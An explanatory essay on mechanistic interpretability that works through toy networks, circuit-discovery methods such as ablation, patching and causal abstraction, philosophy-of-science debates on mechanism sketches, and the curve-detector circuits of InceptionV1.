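# Circuit explanations of trained neural networks, and how far they reach down to the weights

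## Networks, circuits and the three things a circuit explanation can tell us

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by the computation inside it. Researchers differ over what such an explanation should be about, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes work on single units, learned features and circuits. A circuit is a part of the network, with its internal connections, that produces a particular behaviour, such as recognising a dog's head or finishing a sentence with the right name. A circuit explanation identifies the parts and the role of each. Published explanations vary in how much further they go, above all in whether they show how the numbers inside the network make each part perform its role.

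### Neurons, weights and transformers

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a *weight*, then adds the products and a constant, the *bias*, together. It passes the total through a *nonlinearity*, a function whose graph is not a straight line. A common one is the ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative totals into zero.

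Suppose a neuron has two inputs, with weights of 1.5 and −2, and a bias of 0.5. If the inputs are 2 and 1, the total is 1.5 × 2 − 2 × 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the neuron outputs 1.5. If the second input rises to 2, the total drops to −0.5 and the output is 0. The first input excites the neuron because its weight is positive, and the second inhibits it because its weight is negative. The nonlinearity makes the effect of a weight depend on the inputs. With both inputs at 2, raising the first to 2.1 only brings the total to −0.35, so the output stays at 0.

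The output of a neuron on a given input is its *activation*. Activations change with every input. Training sets the weights and biases through a very large number of small corrections, after which they stay the same for every input. Anyone who can run the network can record its activations and immediately see what they respond to. The weights are just as easy to print out, but millions or billions of numbers don't explain anything by themselves.

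Modern language models are mostly *transformers*. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token position, the *residual stream*. In small models the list has hundreds of entries, in large ones tens of thousands. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in:

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

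*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. Each component only adds to the stream, so the final state is the token's original representation plus the contributions of all the components. This is a large part of why researchers can study a transformer's components one at a time.

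*Attention heads* move information from one position to another. Each head has four matrices (grids of weights). It uses the query and key matrices to compute a score for each pair of positions, then turns the scores into shares that add up to one. These shares determine which positions the head takes information from. The value and output matrices determine what information it moves and in what form it writes the result. Elhage and colleagues showed that these two jobs are separable, so researchers can study each as its own matrix. *MLP layers* (multi-layer perceptrons) work within a single position. They consist of neurons like the one above, typically four times as many as the stream has entries, and a further matrix that writes the neurons' outputs back into the stream. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of the small transformers they studied because they had had much less success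 in understanding them.

### Features and circuits

Much of the field's vocabulary goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Olah and colleagues reported on thousands of hours spent examining the network's neurons and made three claims that they called speculative.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" made three claims about neural networks. The first was that *features* are their basic units. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle or a floppy ear. It corresponds to a *direction*, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer or, in the simplest case, a single neuron. The second claim was that weights connect features into *circuits*, which people can study and understand rigorously. The third was that similar features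 and circuits form in different networks. The paper offered only anecdotal evidence for this last claim, a couple of simple visual features that appeared in several architectures.

The claim about circuits matters most here. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the neurons in the previous layer, then applies a ReLU. So if we know what the neurons at both ends of a connection detect, the weight between them should make sense. In several cases it did. The weights into a curve detector are arranged in the shape of a curve. In another circuit, separate pathways handle left-facing and right-facing dog heads. The pathways inhibit each other for several layers, followed by neurons that respond to both orientations.

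Olah and colleagues also proposed a test. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. Few of the methods below come close to meeting this standard, because it concerns the weights themselves and not only the activations they produce. The essay did not apply the test to the dog-head circuit, leaving that for later work.

Later researchers often changed what the word "circuit" covers. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, works out which of two names should end a sentence. Their circuit consists of whole attention heads, which they note is a coarser use of the term than in *Zoom In*. A single head in GPT-2 small contains nearly 200,000 weights, so a diagram that shows it as one labeled box leaves out a great deal of detail.

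### Why single neurons and single weights are hard to read

Some neurons in InceptionV1 have more than one meaning. One responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which have nothing visible in common. Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic*. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. They also found a layer with a neuron dedicated to detecting cars, which looks for windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs.

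They named this *superposition*, which now usually means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, suppose two features, a and b, must pass through a single number h. Let h = a − b, and recover a as ReLU(h) and b as ReLU(−h). If only a is present, with value 1, then h = 1 and we correctly recover 1 and 0. If only b is present, with value 1, then h = −1 and we correctly recover 0 and 1. If both are present with value 1, then h = 0 and both are lost. This method works as long as the features rarely occur together.

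Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training produces such arrangements on its own. They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it, for instance 20 features into 5 dimensions. When most features were present most of the time, the networks kept the 5 most important ones and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more than 5, beginning with opposed pairs like a and b above. Networks without the final ReLU never did this. According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), superposition helps when the features active at any one time are far fewer than the neurons, and the neurons are far fewer than the features.

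Whether large language models work this way is less certain. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still classes superposition in these models as a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have enough neurons for every feature. But superposition is the standard working assumption, and it complicates any attempt to read the weights.

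In the same small case, the connection from a to the recovered value of b has a weight of −1, so a appears to suppress b. The task doesn't require this; the weight is a by-product of the two features sharing one number. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these *interference weights*. They put 100 features into 20 dimensions and trained the network twice from different random starts. The weights that served the task were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. Ignoring small weights would not cleanly remove interference in a more realistic toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, because the useful weights and the interference overlapped in size, as they seem to in at least one real language model. Olah, Turner and Conerly describe all this as preliminary, and suspect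 that interference may be the main obstacle to explaining a model as a whole rather than one input at a time.

### How researchers find a circuit

Because weights are hard to read, most searches for circuits begin with activations and experiments. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual routine. Researchers pick a task and a set of inputs, treat the network as a graph of parts and connections, find the parts that matter for the task, work out by trial and error what each part does, and check the result.

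A toy network makes the steps concrete. It has two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and three hidden neurons, P, Q and R. Its output is P − 2Q + 0.1R, and an output above 0.5 counts as "yes". Leave aside for now the weights that lead from x and y into P, Q and R, and simply run the network on every input:

| x | y | P | Q | R | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
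| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |

The network says "yes" when exactly one input is on, and it gets all four cases right. That is the observation to explain.

*Ablation* removes a part's contribution. The network gets two of the four cases right with P held at 0, three with Q held at 0, and all four with R held at 0. So P and Q seem to matter and R does not. The results depend on the replacement value. P averages 1 over the four inputs, and holding it at 1 leaves three cases right instead of two. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy in GPT-2, perhaps because later parts depend on the average output of earlier ones as a kind of constant. They instead replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing unrelated names, which removes the information about the names but keeps the information about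 the grammar.

*Patching* replaces an activation with the value it has on a different input. If we run the network on (1, 1) but give Q the value 0 that it has on (0, 1), the output jumps from 0 to 2 and the answer changes to "yes". This shows that Q carries the signal the network uses to detect that both inputs are on, whereas ablation showed only that Q matters. *Path patching*, which Wang and colleagues introduced for language models, replaces the activation along only some of a part's outgoing connections, to trace which parts influence which.

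*Pruning* repeats such tests across the whole graph and removes the parts that make no difference. ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), a widely used algorithm, works backwards from the output, patching each connection in turn and deleting it if the score changes by less than a chosen threshold. Faster methods use gradients to estimate the effects of all the patches at once, but somewhat less accurately. In the toy network, pruning leaves P and Q.

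### When a circuit is good enough

Wang and colleagues set out three criteria for judging a proposed circuit. F is the score on the task, here the number of cases right out of four, M is the whole network, and C is the circuit. We run C by ablating everything outside it.

*Faithfulness* means that the circuit performs like the whole network, so the gap between F(M) and F(C) is small. For the circuit made of P and Q, both scores are 4 and the gap is zero. With a finer score there would be a small gap, because removing R changes the output on (1, 0) from 1.1 to 1. Faithfulness always depends on the score and the method of ablation. Sharkey and colleagues cite results from Miller and others in which the measured faithfulness of published circuits varied with the ablation method, and circuits that matched the network on average matched it poorly on individual inputs.

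*Completeness* means that the circuit includes everything the network uses. Suppose the network contained two separate copies of the P and Q pair and output "yes" if either copy did. The first copy alone would score 4 and pass as perfectly faithful, even though it omits the second. Researchers can expose the omission by removing the same parts from the circuit and the network, then comparing them again. With the first copy removed, the network still scores 4 because it has the second copy, while the circuit is empty, outputs "no" every time, and scores 2. A complete circuit would match the network whatever parts were removed from both. A large circuit has too many possible removals to test them all, so researchers test a sample.

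*Minimality* means that every part of the circuit contributes to the score. The circuit made of P, Q and R is faithful and complete but not minimal, because removing R never changes the score, whichever of the other two neurons have already been removed. The test includes these earlier removals because one part of a circuit can hide another's contribution. In the network with two copies, removing P from one copy changes nothing, because the other copy still supplies every "yes". Once the other copy has been removed, removing the same P lowers the score by two cases, so P belongs in the circuit.

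Real circuits rarely do well on every count. Barez and colleagues estimate that a typical circuit accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain.

### Where, what and how

A circuit can fully meet all three criteria and still leave out something important. An explanation may answer any of three questions: where in the network the computation happens, what each part computes, and how the weights compute it.

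Ablation and pruning showed where the toy network does its computation, in P and Q, and the table shows what each part does. P counts the inputs that are on, Q detects when both are on, and the output is the count, minus 2 when both are on. This is a *component-level account*, which names the parts and their jobs without deriving the jobs from the weights. It reads like a full explanation, and many published explanations stop at about this point.

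Q could detect that both inputs are on using different weights. It might compute ReLU(x + y − 1) or ReLU(2x + 2y − 3). Both formulas give 0, 0, 0 and 1 on the four inputs, so every ablation, patch and score above would come out the same for either network, and we can't tell the two networks apart from those experiments.

The two networks nevertheless work differently. If the bias of Q is raised by 0.5 in each, the network with x + y − 1 has Q at 0.5 whenever a single input is on. This cancels the count, so the network gets only two of the four cases right. The network with 2x + 2y − 3 still gets all four. The original networks also differ on inputs outside the table. When both inputs are 0.8, the network with x + y − 1 outputs 0.4, which counts as "no", and the other outputs 1.2, which counts as "yes". Only a *weight-level account*, one that derives what Q does from its weights, its bias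 and the ReLU, predicts either difference. The test in *Zoom In* is therefore stricter than a test of faithfulness.

The literature does not always separate these questions. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the field as moving from whether a property is present in a network, to whether a component causes a behaviour, to what precise algorithm connects input and output. The last stage covers both what the parts do and how the weights make them do it, but an explanation can state the algorithm correctly, as the count-and-subtract story does, without describing the weights. The automatic tools mostly stop before identifying an algorithm. Sharkey and colleagues observe that ACDC and related methods return a subgraph, and people must then work out what its parts do. *S^3martCirc* (2026) makes a similar criticism of methods that learn which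 parts to keep, and adds a measure of each part's role. That measure is computed from activations, so it helps explain what a part does but not how the weights produce that behaviour.

Sharkey and colleagues regard this as a general weakness of the field, which they say has concentrated on activations and paid little attention to how the weights compute them. Component-level accounts can still be useful. An auditor who wants a warning when a model is reasoning about deception may need to know only where to look and roughly what a signal there means. Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, or after someone has changed the model, requires more detail, because the two versions of Q differ in those cases. In the toy network, we can get that detail by looking up two weights and a bias. In a language model, the component may be an attention head with hundreds of thousands of weights, many of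 which serve several features at once and some of which serve none.

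## What makes an explanation mechanistic: sketches, schemas and abstraction

A diagram that shows an attention head as one labelled box leaves out nearly all of the head's weights, but that alone doesn't make it a bad explanation. A doctor can explain how the heart moves blood without mentioning atoms. Since about 2000, philosophers of science have argued over which omissions damage an explanation, mostly with examples from cell biology and neuroscience. Several of them have since written about neural networks.

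### Entities, activities and gaps

Much of the debate starts from *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), which defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are things such as proteins and ions, and activities are what they do, such as binding, bending and opening. A complete description includes both, with no gaps from start to finish. If we write a mechanism as A → B → C, the arrows stand for activities. If nobody can say what activity an arrow stands for, the explanation has a gap, however much we know about A, B and C.

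Every description also has to stop at some level of detail. Molecular biologists usually stop at molecules and ions, and at activities such as pushing, attracting and diffusing. They rarely go down to quantum physics, because nothing they want to explain requires it. Machamer and colleagues call this "bottoming out" and hold that the stopping point depends on the field and can change. For a neural network, the natural stopping point would be multiplication by weights, addition and the nonlinearity, although someone who only wants to know which attention heads pass information to which could reasonably stop at a higher level.

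They distinguish two kinds of description that leave things out. A *mechanism schema* is a shortened, abstract description that people can fill in with parts and activities they already know. "DNA → RNA → protein" is a schema because a biologist can replace each arrow with the molecules and chemical steps involved. A *mechanism sketch* contains black boxes that nobody yet knows how to fill. The two can look identical on paper because the difference is in what researchers know. A sketch can therefore become a schema, with its wording unchanged, once researchers learn how to fill in the black boxes.

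The discovery of how cells make proteins illustrates each kind of trouble. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a sketch that included the energy source and the place in the cell where proteins form, but it had a serious gap, because no step put the amino acids in the right order. In 1954 James Watson filled this gap by proposing that RNA contained a row of differently shaped holes, and that each amino acid fell into the hole that fitted it. He was wrong. Most of the RNA then known turned out to be very similar in species whose DNA was very different, so its holes could hardly have produced such different proteins. An explanation can therefore be false even when every gap is filled, and a circuit diagram with a plausible activity on every arrow could fail in the same way.

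Machamer and colleagues also distinguish abstraction from generality. In some viruses the sequence is RNA → DNA → RNA → protein, which contains as little detail as the usual schema but holds for far fewer organisms. Similarly, a very abstract account of a circuit may be true of only one network.

### The action potential before and after ion channels

The standard test case is the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. During a pulse it rises to about 50 millivolts positive and then falls back. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for this process, which they had fitted to measurements on the giant nerve fibre of the squid. Their equation for the sodium current is:

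I = g × m³ × h × (V − E)

Here g is the membrane's maximum conductance for sodium, V is the voltage across the membrane, and E is the voltage at which the net flow of sodium stops. Both m and h lie between 0 and 1, and further equations give how fast each changes at a given voltage. When V rises, m rises quickly and h falls more slowly. If m rises from 0.1 to 0.9 while h falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the sodium conductance goes from 0.06 per cent of its maximum to about 36 per cent. Sodium then flows in and raises V, which raises m further, so the voltage climbs steeply. The fall in h and an outward flow of potassium bring it down again.

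The equations reproduced the shape and speed of the pulse very well, but nobody knew what m and h stood for. Hodgkin and Huxley had cubed m because the cube fitted their curves. They tentatively pictured charged particles moving in the membrane, but warned that the success of the equations was no evidence for this picture.

Later work on ion channels, the proteins that let ions through the membrane, supplied the missing parts, including an activity for every arrow. Machamer and colleagues describe the sodium channel as textbooks of the 1990s presented it. Part of the protein is a corkscrew-shaped helix carrying evenly spaced positive charges. As the voltage inside the cell rises, it repels these charges and the helix turns, which opens a pore. The protein bends, and two hairpin-shaped sections move into the pore, where their charges let sodium through and keep other ions out. Sodium then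 enters by diffusion and electrical attraction.

Craver and Levy disagree about whether Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 equations explained the action potential. In *Why the Hodgkin and Huxley model does not explain the action potential*, Craver, who co-wrote *Thinking about Mechanisms*, points out that Hodgkin and Huxley themselves denied that the equations explained it. He argues that neuroscientists lacked crucial details until they could describe the molecular and ionic mechanisms that make the equations hold. In *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's achievement?* (2014), Levy argues that the equations leave out molecular details deliberately, and explain the behaviour of the whole cell as the product of many small events.

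The cube in m³h shows how Levy's reading can work. If each channel has three gates that are each open with probability m and a fourth that is open with probability h, all independent, then m³h is the share of channels that are open. The membrane has so many channels that only this share matters, not which channels are open or what their gates consist of.

Which of them is right depends on what the equations are supposed to explain. Given how conductance responds to voltage, the equations explain why the pulse has its shape, and adding the helix would not change that explanation. But they don't explain why conductance responds to voltage, and they can't predict what would happen if someone replaced one of the helix's charged amino acids, because nothing in them represents an amino acid. Someone who labels an attention head by recording when it is active is in much the same position as Hodgkin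 and Huxley. The label may be accurate and may help explain the whole circuit's behaviour, but it doesn't explain why the head behaves that way.

### Are functional analyses sketches?

Psychologists often explain an ability by dividing it into simpler abilities, without saying anything about the brain. Philosophers call this *functional analysis*. Piccinini and Craver argued in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (2011) that functional analyses are mechanism sketches that leave out some structural aspects, and that they become full mechanistic explanations once someone fills these in. They were arguing against the view that psychology is independent of neuroscience. As Barberis explains, that view holds that functional analysis is a distinct kind of explanation and that it is autonomous from the mechanistic kind. Autonomy requires distinctness, so refuting the first claim also refutes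 the second.

Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, reconstructs the reasoning. With one assumption that Piccinini and Craver leave implicit, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Functional analyses and mechanistic explanations both describe what a behaviour depends on.
2. Activities and the things that carry them out depend on each other. There is no checking without something that checks.
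3. Things that depend on each other in this way are inseparable, so a description of the activities alone is incomplete.
4. The two kinds of explanation therefore describe the same kind of dependence, one of them only in part.
5. Explanations that describe the same kind of dependence are of the same kind.
6. The dependences in question make up a mechanism, so a functional analysis is an incomplete mechanistic explanation.

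Most critics attack the claim of inseparability. They accept that every activity needs something to carry it out, but see no reason why an explanation can't describe the activity by itself. Systems made of very different parts can also perform the same steps, and then a description of the steps generalises better than a description of the parts. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim replied that jadeite and nephrite, the two minerals sold as jade, share many properties but are different substances, so what we learn from samples of one may not hold for the other.

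Rumana concedes the point for general types of behaviour and defends the argument only for individual events. Even for individual events, whether the argument holds depends on the question. In a 1969 experiment, Saul Sternberg showed people a list of numbers, waited, and then asked whether a test number had been on it. They took equally long to answer whether it had or not. Sternberg concluded that they checked the whole list every time, because stopping at a match would have made "yes" answers quicker. His conclusion fully explains why a "yes" took as long as a "no" instead of less time, and it doesn't mention the brain. Explaining the response without any such contrast requires much more, because everything that made a difference to the response is relevant.

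We use patching experiments to answer contrastive questions. For example, we can ask why the toy network with neurons P and Q output "no" on (1, 1) but "yes" on (0, 1). "Because Q was active" is a good answer, and adding details about Q's weights would not improve it. So a component-level account can fully answer a contrastive question without fully explaining what the network does.

*Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* also criticizes *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* on different grounds. It says Piccinini and Craver support their central premise by appealing to what functional analyses should be. Someone could accept that psychologists should aim for structural detail and still deny that their present explanations are unfinished mechanistic ones.

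### Leaving detail out on purpose

Arnon Levy and William Bechtel argued in 2013 that some explanations work because they leave out the specific parts and keep only the pattern of connections. For example, in a common pattern of gene regulation, one gene acts on a target both directly and through a slower intermediate gene, and the target turns on only when it receives both signals. A brief signal ends before the intermediate gene has built up, so the target stays off. This holds for any genes connected in this way with the right delays, so adding their chemical names would lengthen the explanation without improving it.

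Piccinini later moved some way towards this position. In 2016, he and Worth Boone argued that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation involves abstraction and does not need the greatest possible detail. If they are right, missing structure makes an explanation a sketch only when that structure is relevant to what is being explained.

Stinson (2013), in *Cognitive Mechanisms and Computational Models*, objects more radically that the information-processing models of psychology are not sketches of mechanisms at all. They include and leave out different kinds of information than mechanistic models do, and do not specify entities and activities even roughly. Stinson's evidence is how the models developed. Biologists began with a crude drawing of the sodium channel, considered several ways its gate might work, and kept adding structure. Psychologists began with a model of attention as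 a filter on incoming information, and replaced it over the following decades with better filter models. A sketch should gain its missing parts as work proceeds, but the psychologists refined the kind of model they already had.

Stinson's objection applies to some explanations of neural networks more than others. If researchers infer from a network's answers that it follows a certain algorithm, their account resembles an attention filter, since it doesn't say where in the network the steps happen. A circuit explanation names particular heads or neurons and can be wrong about them, so it already has the entities that Stinson finds missing in psychology. It may still lack the activities. Stinson's history also suggests judging a research programme over time by whether later papers fill in the boxes or only redraw them.

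### How philosophers describe interpretability

Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), applies these ideas to trained networks. The strategy has three steps taken from earlier work on biological discovery. Researchers divide the system into parts and operations, assign the operations to the parts, and then reassemble the parts in a model to see whether the model behaves like the original. Rabiza's main example is the study of curve detectors by Cammarata and colleagues, who went as far as rebuilding the circuit.

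Rabiza builds on Kästner and Crook, who argued in 2024 that researchers should study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, by looking at how their functions are organised. Many existing techniques explain one decision or one part at a time, and Kästner and Crook object that such results don't combine into an understanding of the whole system. Rabiza adopts their idea of a coordinated search for mechanisms in place of a collection of separate tools.

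Rabiza treats functional analyses of neural networks as mechanism sketches, which intentionally leave out the physical details. This answers a strict mechanist who might object that a network isn't a mechanism, since it is a mathematical object that can run on many kinds of hardware. The physical details are unnecessary for most purposes in explainable AI, but there are exceptions, such as a large language model running on a phone, where the hardware affects performance.

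This use of "sketch" does not fit the original definition­, because engineers know very well how a chip multiplies two numbers.

For Machamer and colleagues, a sketch is missing pieces that nobody can yet supply. Details of the hardware can be supplied, so omitting them does not make an explanation a sketch. The more serious omission is in the network's mathematics, where researchers may know what a part does but not how its weights make it do that. Rabiza's label does not distinguish between these two omissions.

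Rabiza discusses a related worry, raised by the philosopher Kathleen Creel in 2020, that a map of a deep network's parts would explain little because the parts are tiny, simple and very numerous. Rabiza replies that researchers have since found larger units, such as circuits and patterns of activation across many neurons, but concedes that these may leave some of what individual neurons do unclear. Larger units make a network easier to describe, but someone still has to explain how each one works.

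Two other proposals set conditions for explanations. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, who write about neural networks as models of the brain, defend abstraction in mechanistic models but require that a model be detailed enough to run. A diagram of labelled boxes fails this condition unless each label comes with a rule for computing the box's output. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as producing explanations that concern the network itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, trace a step-by-step causal chain, and can be refuted. The requirement of a causal chain closely resembles the unbroken chain of activities in *Thinking about Mechanisms*. It leaves open how small the steps must be, so a component-level account could qualify.

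### Causal abstraction

*Causal abstraction* is a precise way of saying that a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated network. The two must match both when they run undisturbed and when someone intervenes on them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects, each pair either matching or not, and has to judge whether the two pairs are alike in that respect.

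An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. S₁ records whether the first pair match, S₂ records whether the second pair match, and the answer is "yes" if S₁ and S₂ are equal. Now take a small network, simplified from one that Geiger and colleagues built by hand. Its inputs x₁ to x₄ are each 0 or 1, and it has four neurons in its first layer:

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), b = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), c = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), d = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

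Its output is ReLU(a + b − c − d) + ReLU(c + d − a − b), and an output of 0 means "yes". S₁ corresponds to neurons a and b together, not to any single neuron. The first pair match if a and b are both 0, and differ if one of them is 1. Neurons c and d correspond to S₂ in the same way.

On the input (0, 0, 1, 0), the first pair match and the second pair differ. Neuron c is 1, the other three are 0, and the output is 1, which means "no". If we replace c and d with the values they have when the second pair match, both become 0 and the output changes to 0, or "yes". Setting S₂ to "same" in the algorithm also changes its answer to "yes". The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if this agreement holds for every intervention the comparison covers:

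translation of (the network run after an intervention) = the algorithm run after the matching intervention

It does hold here. The pairs (a, b) and (c, d) can each take three combinations of values on real inputs. All nine joint combinations give the answer the algorithm predicts.

The algorithm leaves out whether a or b was active when the first pair differed, but this doesn't affect the output, because the rest of the network uses only their sum. However, the abstraction covers only the values that a and b take on real inputs. No input makes both equal to 1. If we force them to be, the sum is 2, and the network outputs "no" whatever the second pair is. No value of S₁ would make the algorithm do that.

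Trained networks rarely divide this neatly into groups of neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on this task, researchers could not match the variables to groups of neurons, but succeeded after rotating the space of activations so that each variable corresponded to directions that mix several neurons. The definition therefore allows translating the network's variables into new ones before grouping them.

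Geiger and colleagues argue for the importance of causal abstraction from the view that explaining something means identifying what makes a difference to it and answering questions about what would have happened otherwise. People can use an algorithm that passes the test above to answer such questions correctly and to control the network in terms they understand. Geiger and colleagues therefore propose that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of it, after a suitable translation. What counts as suitable has to be restricted, because with unlimited freedom of translation almost any network would implement almost any algorithm.

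They accept that implementation in this sense does not guarantee a good explanation, which should also predict behaviour on new cases. If a child solves the task by comparing two relations, the child should still solve it when arrows replace the faces in the second pair. For language models, they cite work by Huang and others in which finding the variables of an algorithm inside a model helped predict its behaviour on variations of a task, such as a price given in Turkish lira. This is good evidence that such variables can be part of how a model works, but it doesn't show how the weights compute them.

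Every patch gives the same result with either version of Q in the earlier toy network, so the same algorithm is a causal abstraction of both networks. Geiger and colleagues allow more general interventions, including ones that replace the function a part computes, and raising Q's bias by 0.5 would count as one. But the algorithm's description of Q, "Q detects when both inputs are on", doesn't include a bias, so the algorithm has no matching operation unless someone adds the weights to it.

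### Telling a gap from an omission

Two tests follow for any detail an explanation leaves out. The first is whether someone can supply the detail on demand, which separates a schema from a sketch. For a neural network, someone must be able to work out from the weights why the part does its job, not just print the weights. The second is whether leaving the detail out changes any prediction about an intervention. An omission is deliberate and harmless if it passes both tests, but it is a gap if it fails both.

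| Explanation | What it leaves out | Can anyone supply it? | Does the omission affect predictions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most explanations of a network | The chip that runs it | Yes | Rarely |
| Hodgkin and Huxley's equations in 1952 | What lets sodium through the membrane | No | Yes, if someone alters the channel protein |
| "Q detects when both inputs are on" | Q's weights and bias | Yes | Not for inputs of 0 and 1, but yes for inputs of 0.8 or a changed bias |
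| An attention head labelled from its activations | How its matrices produce that behaviour | Often not yet | Yes, if someone edits its weights, and possibly on unfamiliar inputs |

The description of Q is a schema, because anyone can fill it in from two weights and a bias, but it is too abstract for some predictions. Whether an omission is harmless therefore depends on the range of inputs and edits considered, and a researcher who calls an omission harmless should state that range.

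Scientists have difficulty showing that a detail makes no difference when they don't know what the detail is. Cell biologists in 1952, for example, could not alter a protein they had not found. Researchers who study neural networks, however, can change any weight, rerun the network and compare the result with their prediction, even before they understand what the weight does.

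## Curve detectors in a vision network: reading the weights and rebuilding them by hand

The first sustained attempt to explain part of a trained network from its weights covered ten curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1, the photograph classifier from *Zoom In*. A team at OpenAI described the neurons' behaviour in *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) and the weights that produce it in *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021). Curves suited the purpose because they are easy to draw and the neurons are close enough to the image to trace every connection back to the pixels. The work took months, although the team had expected it to take a week.

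### What the ten neurons respond to

A weight between two neurons means little until we know what both neurons detect, so Cammarata and colleagues first studied how the neurons behave. The ten neurons are in layer 3b. Each responds most strongly to curves in one orientation, and less as the curve turns away from it. For one of the neurons, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves (more than 45 degrees off) and images with no curve, without seeing the neuron's activations. The activations separated the four groups cleanly.

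The evidence is weaker for small activations. The neuron is active in only 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly, and Cammarata could see no curve in many of the weak cases. Curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of the neuron's total activation. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. Tracing the activations back one layer gave some support for this, revealing faint curves in many of the images that Cammarata had labelled as having none.

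Drawn curves allowed tighter control. A simple drawing could raise a curve detector's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing the colour or brightness made little difference, but a barely visible change in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

### How to read a convolution

InceptionV1 is a *convolutional* network, meaning each neuron applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. A 5 × 5 grid connects each curve detector to each neuron in the layer before it, with one weight for each relative position. If the top-left weight is positive, the earlier neuron excites the curve detector when the earlier neuron is active above and to the left of the curve detector's position.

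Here is a smaller version, a detector for arches (the top half of a circle). Its inputs are three neurons that detect short lines, each with an output of 0 or 1. Its bias is −2, and any weight not in the table is 0.

| Position in the grid | Rising line | Flat line | Falling line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle left | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Top centre | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Middle right | −1 | 0 | +1 |

An arch rises on the left, is flat at the top and falls on the right, so the total is 3 − 2 = 1 and the detector is active. A flat line across the top gives 1 − 2 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. A cup, the bottom half of a circle, falls on the left and rises on the right, which gives −2 − 2 = −4. A hatched texture with all three kinds of line at every position gives 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, so the detector stays off. Without the negative weights, the texture would score 1, the same as the arch.

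Olah and colleagues found this arrangement in the trained weights, with early curve detectors from the previous layer in place of my short lines. The weights from an early detector with the same orientation are positive along the path of the curve and zero or slightly negative around it, so at each point the curve detector responds to a smaller curve along the *tangent*, the direction of the larger curve at that point. The weights from an early detector with the opposite orientation are negative all along the path. The neuron's totals before the ReLU are consistent with this reading, since they are highest for matching curves, near zero for straight lines, and lowest for opposing curves.

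The grids that Olah and colleagues displayed show products of two sets of weights, rather than the network's own weights. The network first compresses the earlier layer into a smaller number of intermediate neurons, then applies the 5 × 5 convolution. Multiplying the weights from these two steps ignores the ReLU between them. Suppose an intermediate neuron computes ReLU(a − b) and passes the result on with a weight of 1. After multiplication, b appears to have a weight of −1. If a and b are both 1, b does cancel a. But if a is 0 and b is 1, the intermediate neuron outputs 0 instead of −1, so b has no inhibitory effect. Some of the inhibition visible in such a grid may therefore be weaker than it looks.

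### From edges to curves

The explanation starts with the first layer's *Gabor filters*, which are striped patterns of weights that respond to an edge at a particular angle when a particular side is lighter. Most come in pairs, one the negative of the other. Let d be the weighted sum of one filter's inputs, positive if the left side of the edge is lighter and negative if the right side is. The filter outputs ReLU(d) and its partner outputs ReLU(−d). A second-layer neuron that adds the two computes the absolute value of d, so it gives 3 whether d is 3 or −3. It detects the edge whichever side is lighter, and we can derive this entirely from the weights and the ReLU.

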